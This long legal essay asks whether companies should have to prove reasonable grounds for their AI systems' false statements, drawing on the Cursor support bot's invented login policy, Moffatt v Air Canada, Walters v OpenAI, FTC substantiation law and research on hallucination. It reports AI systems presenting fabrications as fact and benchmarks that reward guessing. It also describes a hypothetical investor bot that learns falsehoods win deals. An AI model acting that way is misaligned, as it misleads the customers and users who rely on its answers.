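# What evidence could show that an AI company had reasonable grounds to trust its model's statements

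## The duty to prove a basis for what a model says

Companies now let AI systems answer customers, investors and patients on their behalf, and some of the answers are false. The law could respond by making a company liable for a false statement by its AI system unless the company proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Reasonable grounds are facts known to the speaker at the time that would lead a reasonable person to believe the statement. This rule is hypothetical, and no general AI statute is known to contain it. It combines narrower rules already in force, including English law on statements that induce contracts and laws that require sellers of drugs and foods to back up their claims.

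A small case from April 2025 gives an idea of what the rule would involve. Users of Cursor, a coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. When they wrote to customer support, they got a reply signed "Sam" saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Anysphere had no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot, as Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologised on Reddit for the incorrect response and said that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. By then some users were reportedly cancelling their subscriptions.

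If one of them had sued with the rule in force, the case would have depended on what Anysphere knew when the email went out, since the company had already admitted that the statement was false. The court would need to know whether anyone had tested the bot on questions about logins, how often it had been wrong, whether it could draw on the company's actual policies, and what Anysphere had set it up to do when those policies held no answer. Neither the apology nor a later repair would be a defence, because the grounds must exist when the statement is made.

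### How a false statement reaches a user

A language model is a program that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each from the probabilities it computes for what could come next. In pretraining, it learns these probabilities from a very large body of text. In post-training, the company adjusts them, often with the aim of reducing false statements. The model can write without looking anything up, although many companies give it a search tool or a set of documents. Sam's sentence about a login policy was presumably just a likely-sounding reply to a complaint about logouts.

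A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Earlier translation and summarisation systems had the same fault. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the common feature as plausible language with too little grounding in the input, retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared writing valid sentences with an easier job, which is sorting sentences into valid and invalid. Take a pile of sentences, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model as the sorter: any sentence to which it gives more than a certain probability counts as valid. For a model fresh from pretraining, they proved that

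error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous sentences that the model might plausibly produce. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. For a person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so V/E is tiny. If the birthday is missing from the training text, the model can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance. Its error rate at sorting is then one half, which the bound doubles to one, so almost any date the model offers will be wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of all the birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for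 Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

The proof concerns pretraining. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors of this kind, and post-training could in principle move a model partway toward this. Kalai and colleagues say models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

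A company in court can argue that errors are a known property of the technology and not a sign of its own carelessness. But that means it knew before launch that some of its bot's statements would be false, and it could have set the bot to decline to answer or to pass the question to a person. Anysphere's position would be worse than that of a company whose model got a stranger's birthday wrong, because Anysphere itself knew whether it had a new login policy.

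Nobody there caught the mistake because nobody read the email before it was sent. The bot writes its reply after the question arrives, and having a person check every reply would bring back most of the labour the bot was meant to save. Companies are automating more of their support. In December 2025, Truell told a conference that an AI help desk was handling 80% of support tickets from Cursor's own employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI Help Desk*). A company can still examine the system in advance: the model, its instructions, the documents it draws on and its results in tests.

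The developer that trains a model and the deployer that offers it to users are often different companies. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, divides the work further into data collection, training, software design, fine-tuning for a special task, testing, release and monitoring, each of which a different firm may handle. In its example of a medical diagnosis system, the healthcare provider can stop using the tool at any time but may have had little control over its design. The firm that prepared the data may have influenced the system a great deal, though it has no contact with patients.

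With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and users can ask about anything. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026) reports that an Australian firm asked the chatbot how to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of fireworks, sent its application to the address it received, and missed the deadline because the address did not exist. The commissioner refused to give it more time. A company can test a support bot for one product on most of the questions its customers are likely to ask, but no one can test ChatGPT on every office in the world that accepts applications by email.

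### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant carries the burden of proof, which is the duty to persuade the court of the facts on which the claim depends. The usual standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning that the facts are more likely true than not. An evidential burden is lighter because the party carrying it need only produce some evidence on a point, and the other side must then persuade the court. A reverse onus requires the defendant to prove a point that the claimant or prosecutor would normally have to prove.

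The difference between an evidential burden and a reverse onus could decide a case. Suppose Anysphere produces one favourable test report, and the judge still cannot tell whether the company had good reason to trust the bot. If Anysphere carries only an evidential burden, the report is enough and the customer loses. Under a reverse onus, which the reasonable-grounds rule imposes, the doubt counts against Anysphere.

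One alternative to this duty is the law of negligence, under which the customer has to prove fault in what people did. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a UK taskforce of lawyers took this view in July 2026, looking for fault in careless decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in the output itself. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same argument about defamation, where it says the careless design or operation of a machine can be the fault as much as a human slip can, so no new legislation is necessary. That seems right as doctrine, but few people would try to prove such fault over a software subscription. The company holds the instructions, logs and test results, and the Law Commission warns that a victim may need to prove why an AI system produced the output it did.

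Strict liability is the other extreme, where the company pays for the harm however careful it was. European product liability law works roughly this way for defective goods, partly to put responsibility on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. Slaughter and May report that in England this kind of liability probably covers AI only inside physical products. Strict liability still rewards care, because a company with fewer errors pays less often. But since no amount of testing can protect a deployer from liability, it may withdraw a useful bot or fill every answer with caveats.

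The middle rule is a reverse onus, which requires the company to prove that it had reasonable grounds. English law already applies this rule to people in one setting, under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. The three rules differ most in practice when records are missing. If Anysphere had kept no test results, the customer would probably lose under a rule that put the burden of proof on the customer, while Anysphere would lose under the reverse onus. Under strict liability, the court would not need to consider whether Anysphere had reasonable grounds. The middle rule therefore gives companies a strong reason to test and to keep the results. It also lets the defendant choose which tests to run, so a court would have to check whether the company had chosen mostly easy ones.

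### What a company can believe

"Reasonable grounds to believe" implies a speaker who has the statement in mind, but nobody at Anysphere had Sam's sentence in mind. A company also has no mind of its own. In criminal cases, courts generally attribute to it the state of mind of a relevant human being, but there was no such person here.

The Law Commission considers a worse case, involving the UK crime of knowingly or recklessly making a false statement to induce someone to enter certain financial agreements. A company has an AI system handle all its communication with investors, and the system learns that false statements about the company's products win more agreements. No employee reads the messages. Knowledge is hard to prove because the company did not know of any particular falsehood. Recklessness requires that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, so that charge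 may fail too if the risk looked remote when the system went into use. If both fail, nobody would be guilty, even though investors signed because of false statements.

A reverse onus shifts the difficulty from the claimant to the company, which must prove grounds for a belief it never held. Read literally, the rule would amount to strict liability for every company that lets a model answer unchecked.

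A company could argue that it believed its bot was reliable, even if it had no belief about each statement the bot made. Similarly, a grocer does not see most of the labels that the shop's scale prints and has no view on whether a given packet weighs 412 grams. But the grocer believes that the scale is accurate, based on its last inspection and the lack of complaints, and so trusts each label. The comparison is strained because a scale does one job, while a bot that is reliable on prices may be unreliable on login policies. An informed company also cannot believe that everything its bot tells people is true. At most, it can believe that statements of a certain kind are very probably true, and it is unclear whether that is a sufficient basis for a statement that turned out to be false.

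The other solution is for a court to drop the requirement of belief and ask whether a reasonable company, knowing what this one knew, would have let the system answer that kind of question without supervision. This is a negligence test in which the company bears the burden of proof. It is the tidier solution, and a company would defend itself with much the same evidence under either.

The model is not the defendant, and what matters in law, as the Law Commission puts it, is whether the relevant person had the knowledge. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) offers a human parallel in which a spokesperson sincerely tells the public something her colleagues know to be false. She has not lied, but one might well say that the company has. Asking what the model itself believes is still less fanciful than it sounds. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses experiments on two models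 of the LLaMA family, in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether an input was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

### The "negligent falsehoods" proposal

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise this. Their main test leaves out belief because a rule that AI systems must say only what they believe would be hard to check. If training rewarded a useful falsehood, a system could also comply with such a rule by coming to believe the falsehood.

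Evaluators would apply the definition in two steps. They would first decide how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known by then, including facts discovered after it was made. The acceptable likelihood would vary with the subject and with how confidently the statement was worded, so even a statement more likely true than false could fail if it sounded certain. They would then judge whether the statement was negligent, given the information the system had and what AI systems could do at the time. One method is to put the same question to comparable systems. Evans and colleagues imagine a sales bot that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one band of it. If nearly all similar bots would have given a more accurate answer or admitted ignorance, the claim was negligent. The comparison ignores how capable the bot was, since otherwise a company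 could protect itself by deploying a weak one. The method fails where every system in a trade has the same incentive to distort the truth, and evaluators might then have to build a benchmark system.

Sam's email would almost certainly fail. A bot given Cursor's real policies should have been able to detect that none of them mentioned the logouts. If Anysphere had not supplied the policies, the email would still fail, because Evans and colleagues would hold a developer or owner responsible for information it should have given the system.

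The standard proposed by Evans and colleagues can still give a different result from a duty to prove reasonable grounds, because it measures the statement against the state of the art, whereas the reasonable-grounds rule depends on what the company knew. Under their standard, a company with years of excellent test results would be in breach if its bot made a mistake that comparable bots avoid, and a company that had tested nothing could avoid breach if the falsehood would have fooled every system then available. They also do not propose reversing the burden of proof. The evaluators investigate, and the people behind the system may submit evidence.

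The law doesn't usually require people to avoid every negligent falsehood, and they often face liability only if they meant to deceive or if the falsehood did harm. Evans and colleagues defend a stricter standard for AI partly on the ground that the usual restraints on human lying are weak here. Intent is hard to find in a machine, a bot has no reputation to lose, and a company that automates its lies needs no human accomplices who might expose it. They also expect high standards to be less burdensome for AI. AI systems may become more accurate than people, and a company can record everything they say, which would be intolerable surveillance if done to a person. Checking whether a statement was true is often easier than tracing the harm it did, and limiting what machines may assert doesn't restrict human free speech. The argument about accuracy was a forecast in 2021, so Evans and colleagues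 wanted the standard to start low and rise as the technology improved.

Certifiers would judge compliance by examining a system before release, and adjudicators by ruling on statements that somebody challenged afterwards. Either could be a public agency, an industry body or a decentralised group like Wikipedia. A certifier has to be sure that the system on sale is the one it examined. It also needs many test conversations that resemble what real users will type, since measuring an error rate of one in a thousand requires thousands of inputs at a minimum. Adjudicators can work from real conversations, provided someone has kept the statement and its context. Because they rule on individual claims, they are also a more tempting target for anyone who wants to control what AI systems may assert. Evans and colleagues take that danger seriously, and would let a system put forward even a very unpopular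 view so long as it admits its uncertainty and makes clear that most experts disagree.

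## What "reasonable grounds" means where the speaker must prove them

Section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, which applies in England and Wales, makes some speakers prove they had reasonable grounds for a false statement that led to a contract. *Careless Whispers and (Sweet) Little Lies* (Foxton, 2025), a lecture by a judge of the Commercial Court, describes it as the statutory form of the standard case, in which one party makes a false statement and the other believes it, signs a contract and loses money.

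### Section 2(1), element by element

The claimant must first show that the other party to the contract made a false statement of fact, that the claimant then entered into the contract, and that loss followed. If the speaker would have had to pay damages had the statement been a lie, the Act makes the speaker pay them even if the speaker was honest. In practice, this test requires that the speaker intended the claimant to act on the statement and that the claimant did so.

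To avoid liability, the speaker must prove that they actually believed the statement was true, and had reasonable grounds to believe it, up to the time the contract was made. A seller who learns on Tuesday that Monday's figure was wrong has no defence if the buyer, still relying on it, signs on Wednesday. Similarly, if a company uses a sales bot, a complaint that arrives between the bot's answer and the customer's order could take away a defence the company had when the bot answered.

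A company would probably struggle to disown its bot's statements. Foxton notes that courts are flexible about whose statement it is, and recalls holding defendants liable in deceit for marketing material that someone else had issued, because they controlled its content. A company that writes its bot's instructions also has considerable control, though those cases concerned people. Belief is the harder element, because the Act requires the speaker to have believed the statement, and there may be nobody at the company who had the bot's sentence in mind.

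Most support bots fall outside the section because their statements don't induce anyone to enter a contract. Sam wrote to people who already subscribed to Cursor, so its email induced no contract unless it persuaded someone to renew. The fireworks firm missed a deadline after sending its application to a non-existent address, but that address hadn't led it to sign up for ChatGPT. The Act also gives no damages to consumers who have a right to redress for the same conduct under the consumer protection regulations of 2008. Between businesses, a term that excludes liability for misrepresentation works only if the company can show that the term is reasonable.

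### The barges that could not carry 1,600 tonnes

The best guide to what counts as reasonable grounds is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Howard Marine and Dredging Co. Ltd v A. Ogden & Sons* (1977). In 1974 Ogdens, an excavation firm, was bidding for work on a sewage works on Tyneside. The job involved carrying earth out to sea and dumping it, which Ogdens had never done, so it asked five barge owners for prices. One of them, Howards, had two idle German-built barges.

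Howards' marine manager, O'Loughlin, at first gave each barge's capacity as 850 cubic metres. He was thinking of the silt the barges had carried at Felixstowe, which weighed 1.24 tonnes per cubic metre, but Ogdens' men had in mind Tyneside clay, which weighed two tonnes per cubic metre. That volume of clay would have sunk a barge. The trial judge found that this was an honest misunderstanding and that O'Loughlin had made no false statement.

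At a meeting on 11 July, Ogdens asked for the barges' capacity in tonnes. O'Loughlin said it was about 1,600, subject to weather, fuel and the time of year. The true figure was about 1,053. He had looked the barges up in Lloyd's Register, the standard reference work on ships, which listed their deadweight (the total weight a ship can carry, fuel included) as 1,800 tonnes, and had subtracted a margin. The register's figure was wrong, which was rare. The German ship's papers in Howards' London office, which O'Loughlin had seen, gave 1,055 tonnes.

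Ogdens hired the barges in October and confirmed the real figure the following March, when the excavation was already running late. Ogdens refused to pay the rest of the hire charges. Howards sued for £93,183, and Ogdens claimed £600,000 for the misstatement.

Everyone accepted that O'Loughlin was honest. The trial judge decided he had not been negligent either, and dismissed Ogdens' claim. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bridge thought the judge had asked the wrong question. In negligence, the care a speaker owes depends on the circumstances, and an answer given from memory at a meeting with a long agenda may require very little. Under section 2(1), those circumstances make no difference. Once the claimant proves that the statement was false, the speaker must prove that he had a reasonable ground for it, which Bridge called an "absolute obligation".

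O'Loughlin said he had preferred the register because the German figure was for fresh water and because people who dealt in barges like these talked about volume, not weight. Bridge rejected both reasons. O'Loughlin had accepted that fresh water would change the figure by 25 or 30 tonnes at most, but his figure was wrong by more than 500. An interest in volume was no reason to pick one weight over another. Bridge also pointed out that when O'Loughlin noticed the two sources conflicted on the barges' registered tonnage, he had correctly followed the German papers. Experts agreed, as common sense suggests, that a ship's own papers are normally more reliable than a register derived from them. Bridge therefore found that Howards had failed to prove reasonable ground. Lord Justice Shaw agreed, and would have found Howards negligent as well, since O'Loughlin only had to read documents that his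 firm already held.

Lord Denning dissented. He noted that the shipping trade treated Lloyd's Register as authoritative, that the 1,800 figure had stuck in O'Loughlin's mind, and that the papers were in London while O'Loughlin was in Yorkshire. He accepted the trial judge's finding that O'Loughlin had seen the German figure but it "did not register". Bridge questioned that finding because O'Loughlin had given that answer about an earlier German document, which lacked the crucial figure. The judges also disagreed about what counts as a ground. Denning was satisfied that O'Loughlin had a respectable source in mind, while the majority wanted him to justify setting aside a better one. Denning would also have let Howards rely on a clause that made acceptance of the barges conclusive evidence of their fitness, but Bridge read the clause as covering only what an ordinary inspection would reveal.

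A generally reliable source is therefore not enough when better evidence in the speaker's own files contradicts it, unless the speaker can justify preferring that source. This is awkward for AI companies, because a model that is right 98% of the time is a generally reliable source, as Lloyd's Register is. If the company's own tests show that the model often gets refund terms wrong, the 98% figure will not support a statement about refunds.

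O'Loughlin had actually looked at the German figure, which leaves open the harder case of a document that nobody read. A large company may hold thousands of test results and complaints that nobody responsible for the bot has read. Shaw's remarks on negligence suggest that holding the document is enough, but he was the only judge who found negligence. Under a rule about facts known to the speaker, the company could argue that it did not know what was in an unread log. If a court accepted that argument, companies would have a reason not to read their logs.

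### Australia, Canada and the European Union

Section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law concerns statements about the future, such as a promise that a bot will halve a shop's support costs. Such a statement counts as misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for it, and the court presumes there were none unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. Under subsection (3), this presumption does not place the onus of proving reasonable grounds on anyone, and producing some evidence does not by itself establish them. The burden is only evidential, so one respectable test report would meet it. For statements about present facts, reasonable grounds are no defence, because Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in trade however careful the speaker was.

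Canada goes further than Australia. Under section 74.01(1)(b) of the Competition Act, a claim to the public about a product's performance, efficacy or length of life must rest on an "adequate and proper test", and whoever makes the claim has to prove that it does. In the Chatr Wireless case, Rogers, which owned the Chatr phone brand, had advertised that Chatr customers would have fewer dropped calls than customers of the new rival networks. In 2013 an Ontario court found that the claim was not false or misleading, but that Rogers had still broken the law in some cities by advertising before it tested its network against certain rivals. The court later imposed a penalty of C$500,000. It also rejected the argument that the testing rule was an unjustified limit on free expression.

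Rogers would not have been liable under section 2(1), because a claimant there must first prove that the statement was false. The Canadian rule is also stricter about what counts as support. A Canadian advertiser needs a test, whereas O'Loughlin might have satisfied section 2(1) with a good reference book if his own files had not contradicted it.

Article 12 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive gives courts more discretion. National courts or authorities must have the power to demand evidence that a trader's factual claim is accurate, where the demand seems appropriate in the particular case. If the trader produces no evidence, or too little, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. Because the evidence has to show that the claim is accurate, the article doesn't exclude tests that the trader ran after making the claim. For the same reason, excellent grounds for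 the claim would not help the trader if it was false.

The European rule still comes closest to covering what a bot tells a customer. The directive applies to what a trader communicates before, during or after a sale, in direct connection with selling or supplying a product. An email to a consumer about a login policy could well fall within it. An authority could then ask Anysphere for evidence that the policy existed. There was no such policy, so that request would largely settle the case.

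### Substantiation in the United States

Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long required advertisers to hold evidence for their claims. The doctrine goes back to a 1972 case in which Pfizer had advertised that its sunburn treatment would anaesthetise nerves in the skin. The FTC held that the company needed a "reasonable basis" before making such a claim. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, stresses its most severe consequence, which is that an advertiser without prior support breaks the law even if the claim is true.

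The reasoning is that a seller who advertises that the cream numbs the skin also implies having some reason to think so. In its *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation*, the FTC assumes that consumers expect a reasonable basis unless there is evidence that they expect something else. If an advertisement refers to particular support, as in "tests prove", the seller must have that support.

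The commission weighs six factors, listed by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, to decide how much evidence is enough: the type of claim, the type of product, the benefit to consumers if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, how easily the seller could have gathered evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. Drug and supplement claims can require clinical trials. A company needs very little evidence to say its chatbot writes good limericks, but a lot to say it reads X-rays as well as a radiologist, because a false claim about X-rays could lead to deaths and radiologists would expect a proper comparison.

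The factors help a court judging an AI company more than the bare phrase in section 2(1) does, because they give the judge something to weigh. Skipping an easy test counts against the company. If a few hundred sample questions would have revealed that a bot invents login policies, the company probably has no good excuse for not asking them.

But the American burden is formally lighter than the English one, because the FTC must prove that the advertiser lacked a reasonable basis. In *FTC v. QT* (2006), a federal court required the advertiser to identify the evidence it relied on, and the FTC to then prove that evidence inadequate. This is closer to Australia's evidential burden than to a reverse onus. An advertiser with no evidence still fails the first step, because it has nothing to identify. Customers cannot use the doctrine directly, since only the FTC can sue under section 5.

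The commission has already applied the doctrine to an AI product. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that Workado had no competent and reliable evidence for the figure when it made the claim. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy, and that it was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text, which the FTC compared to a coin toss.

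Workado settled, so no court ruled on any of this. The commission approved the final order, dated 21 August 2025, by three votes to none. Under the order, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. Each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

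Even if the 98% figure had been right for academic essays, it would not have supported a claim about marketing copy. The problem is much like the one with O'Loughlin's source, which was reliable about ships in general but wrong about two barges.

### Claims about a product and claims by it

The FTC challenged a sentence in Workado's advertising, not the verdicts its detector gave customers about their texts, although each verdict was also a statement and about half of those on ordinary text were wrong. The commission's earlier AI cases have the same focus. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) describes them as cases about deceptive claims by companies marketing AI tools.

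A company makes a claim such as "98% accurate" once, in advance, and one well-designed test can support it. Its product may then make millions of statements that nobody has seen beforehand. Even if the company fully substantiates the 98% rate, some of those statements will be false, and a particular customer could have received one of them.

The two kinds of claim overlap when a bot describes a product it is selling. If the sales bot that Evans and colleagues imagine tells a shopper that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, the statement is both an AI system's output and a seller's claim about the hat. It would be odd if the seller needed evidence to print the claim on a label but not to have a bot type it. Ordinary substantiation rules could probably cover that statement without any new law. They would not cover ChatGPT's answer about where to send an application over seized fireworks,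 because that answer does not advertise anything.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the FTC published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which comes closer to addressing model outputs. President Trump had ordered it in December 2025 as part of a campaign against state laws that, in his administration's view, force AI models to alter truthful outputs.

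*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the theory in full. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems pursue users' objectives faithfully and accurately, within the limits of technology and resources. Consumers therefore reasonably expect the systems to aim at truthful and accurate outputs. Under this theory, a company deceives consumers if it secretly steers its system towards another objective, such as correcting what it regards as historical injustices in the facts. It can avoid liability by disclosing the objective, but a line deep in the terms of service may not be enough.

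The proposal does not require a company to substantiate each of its chatbot's outputs, even if every chatbot comes with an implied promise of truthful outputs. That promise is about what the system aims at, so an honest mistake does not break it. The FTC therefore treats hallucinations separately. In its view, those that result from technological limits do not in themselves violate section 5, although misstatements about how often they occur may. Sayyed (2026) criticises most of the proposal in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, but wants the commission to keep and expand this distinction.

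The proposal would extend the list of claims about the product. A company would need a reasonable basis for the implied claim that its system aims at accuracy, and records of how it trained and instructed the system could provide that basis. If it published a hallucination rate, it would need tests to support the number. Sam's invented login policy would not by itself put Anysphere in breach.

The line between a technological limit and a design decision is less clear than the FTC suggests, however. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because developers score them in ways that reward guessing. A false answer from such a model comes from both a limit of the technology and a choice about what to reward. It is unclear whether the commission would call high test scores an undisclosed objective, since its examples of such objectives are all political.

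Sayyed doubts that the implied promise exists. When an implied claim is not clear from the advertisement itself, the commission's policy calls for outside evidence of what consumers understood, such as surveys. Here the commission inferred one promise for a whole industry from the slogans of several companies, including "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed regards as puffery that nobody takes literally. The proposal also cites a finding that people accept AI outputs unchecked more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on AI, but not what they believe about its training objectives. That seems right, and it would matter to any court that tried to derive a duty of accuracy from marketing alone.

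#### Free speech

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups that filed a joint comment, argue that the proposal would make the government an arbiter of truth. They say there is no neutral version of a model for a developer to return to, because post-training always involves choices about how the model should answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and the groups think developers' choices are protected too. They compare the policy to a hypothetical one for newspapers, in which an agency decides that papers have implicitly promised the truth and orders any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

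The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) separates expressive uses of AI from conduct the government may regulate, such as screening job applicants. It warns that forcing companies to describe their editorial choices could be unconstitutional compelled speech.

ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, accepts that the FTC may police false advertising of AI products but regards a chatbot's answers as protected expression. American law protects many false statements, and ICLE argues that the government must carry the full burden of proof when it relies on the exception for fraud. This argument counts more against the hypothetical reasonable-grounds rule than against the FTC's proposal, because the rule would shift that burden to the speaker. ICLE adds that the major providers already warn users about errors; OpenAI, for example, states that accuracy "will never reach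 100%". Such warnings helped OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*.

Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed worries about the proposal's political slant but notes that *Moody* did not decide the status of AI outputs and that the government can still restrict fraud. The FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, makes a practical case for intervention, arguing that the systems' integrity is a consumer protection issue because people now use them for financial, legal and medical help.

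The predicted reply works well for Workado's 98% claim. It also seems to work for a support bot that describes its own company's terms, because a seller describing its product to a customer is very different from a newspaper. It is weak for a chatbot's answer about history, where the only commercial statement is a promise of accuracy that the commission has inferred from slogans. A reasonable-grounds rule in the United States would therefore be safest if it covered only what companies' bots tell customers about the companies' own goods and services.

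#### Authority and present status

Commenters also dispute the FTC's power to do this. Sayyed argues that a policy statement is not binding, and that the commission would need formal rulemaking to create a new nationwide category of deceptive practice. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) likewise describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The sharpest dispute is over the suggestion that section 5 overrides conflicting state laws, in particular Colorado's law on AI and discrimination. Sayyed sees no conflict, because a company could adjust its system as Colorado requires and tell its users so. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could reply that such laws push developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully.

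The proposal currently has no legal force. The commission voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. At the end of August the official record still listed it as a proposed statement with no effective date, and no final version is known to have followed.

At an event on 25 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that existing law already makes companies answerable for what their AI agents do, and that "audit trails tell the real story". On that basis, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, predicts that to survive an investigation under section 5, companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied. In late 2025, however, the same commission cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews, after concluding that the original action had not met the legal requirements of section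 5.

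## How courts have judged chatbot statements so far

No court is known to have applied a reasonable-grounds rule to a chatbot, but courts in Canada, the United States and Germany have ruled on false chatbot statements under negligence, defamation and unfair competition law. The claimant usually had the burden of proof, although a court in Munich put part of it on the company. Few of the companies offered much evidence that they had taken care.

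### An airline that filed nothing

In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date, even after the trip. Its answer linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover trips already taken. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay the refund.

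In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt carried the burden of proof, including proving that the airline had been careless. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer but no way of knowing how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. It argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told people, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the first argument "a remarkable submission". He answered the second by saying that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88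 in damages.

The finding of carelessness has little support, because Rivers did not describe what a careful airline would have done. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets this omission on his blog and suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the bot. He later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the airline had not used AI to develop the bot. If so, the defence would have been harder, since somebody probably wrote the wrong answer in advance and a colleague could have checked it.

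Rivers drew an adverse inference against Air Canada, meaning that he assumed it was holding back evidence because it would not help its case, but only about the price of a bereavement fare. On the question of care, he found for Moffatt without drawing one. Air Canada therefore lost by staying silent, much as it would have under a reverse onus, even though the burden of proof was formally on Moffatt. With a respectable test report, the airline might have won, because Moffatt would have had no evidence to counter it.

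### An expert whom nobody contradicted

OpenAI filed evidence when Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued it for defamation. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes how Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT in May 2023 to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. In a new session he gave it only a link, and ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet. When he entered the link again, it produced a summary of an embezzlement case, and on the next attempt it named Walters as the defendant. Riehl sat on the group's board and knew Walters well, so he quickly saw that this was wrong.

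In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* gives three separate grounds for the ruling. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence, let alone "actual malice" (knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is), which public figures must prove. Finally, Walters had admitted that he suffered no loss.

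Walters had the burden of proof throughout. As OpenAI pointed out, a defendant without that burden can simply identify gaps in the other side's evidence and need not disprove the claim. OpenAI still submitted a report by an expert, Jules White. He wrote that the company had trained its models on enormous amounts of data, then used human feedback to train them towards answers people preferred. He added that the models did very well on various benchmarks, and that nobody could predict and prevent every error of this kind.

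Walters did not try to rebut any of this. According to the ruling, as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done in OpenAI's place or that OpenAI had done less. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make things up. The court replied that this would be strict liability, not negligence.

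The court was right about negligence. Knowing that some of its diagnoses will be wrong does not by itself make a hospital careless. But a company that knows of a risk should have to explain how it addressed that risk, and in this case only the company's side offered an expert explanation. Eric Goldman's blog also warns that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

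#### If OpenAI had carried the burden

Under a reverse onus, OpenAI would have had to prove reasonable grounds to believe that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. White's report would have been poor evidence of that because it describes the company's efforts, and the passages in OpenAI's statement of facts give no error rate for legal summaries or anything else. High benchmark scores might show that ChatGPT was better than its rivals, but it could still have been wrong about lawsuits often.

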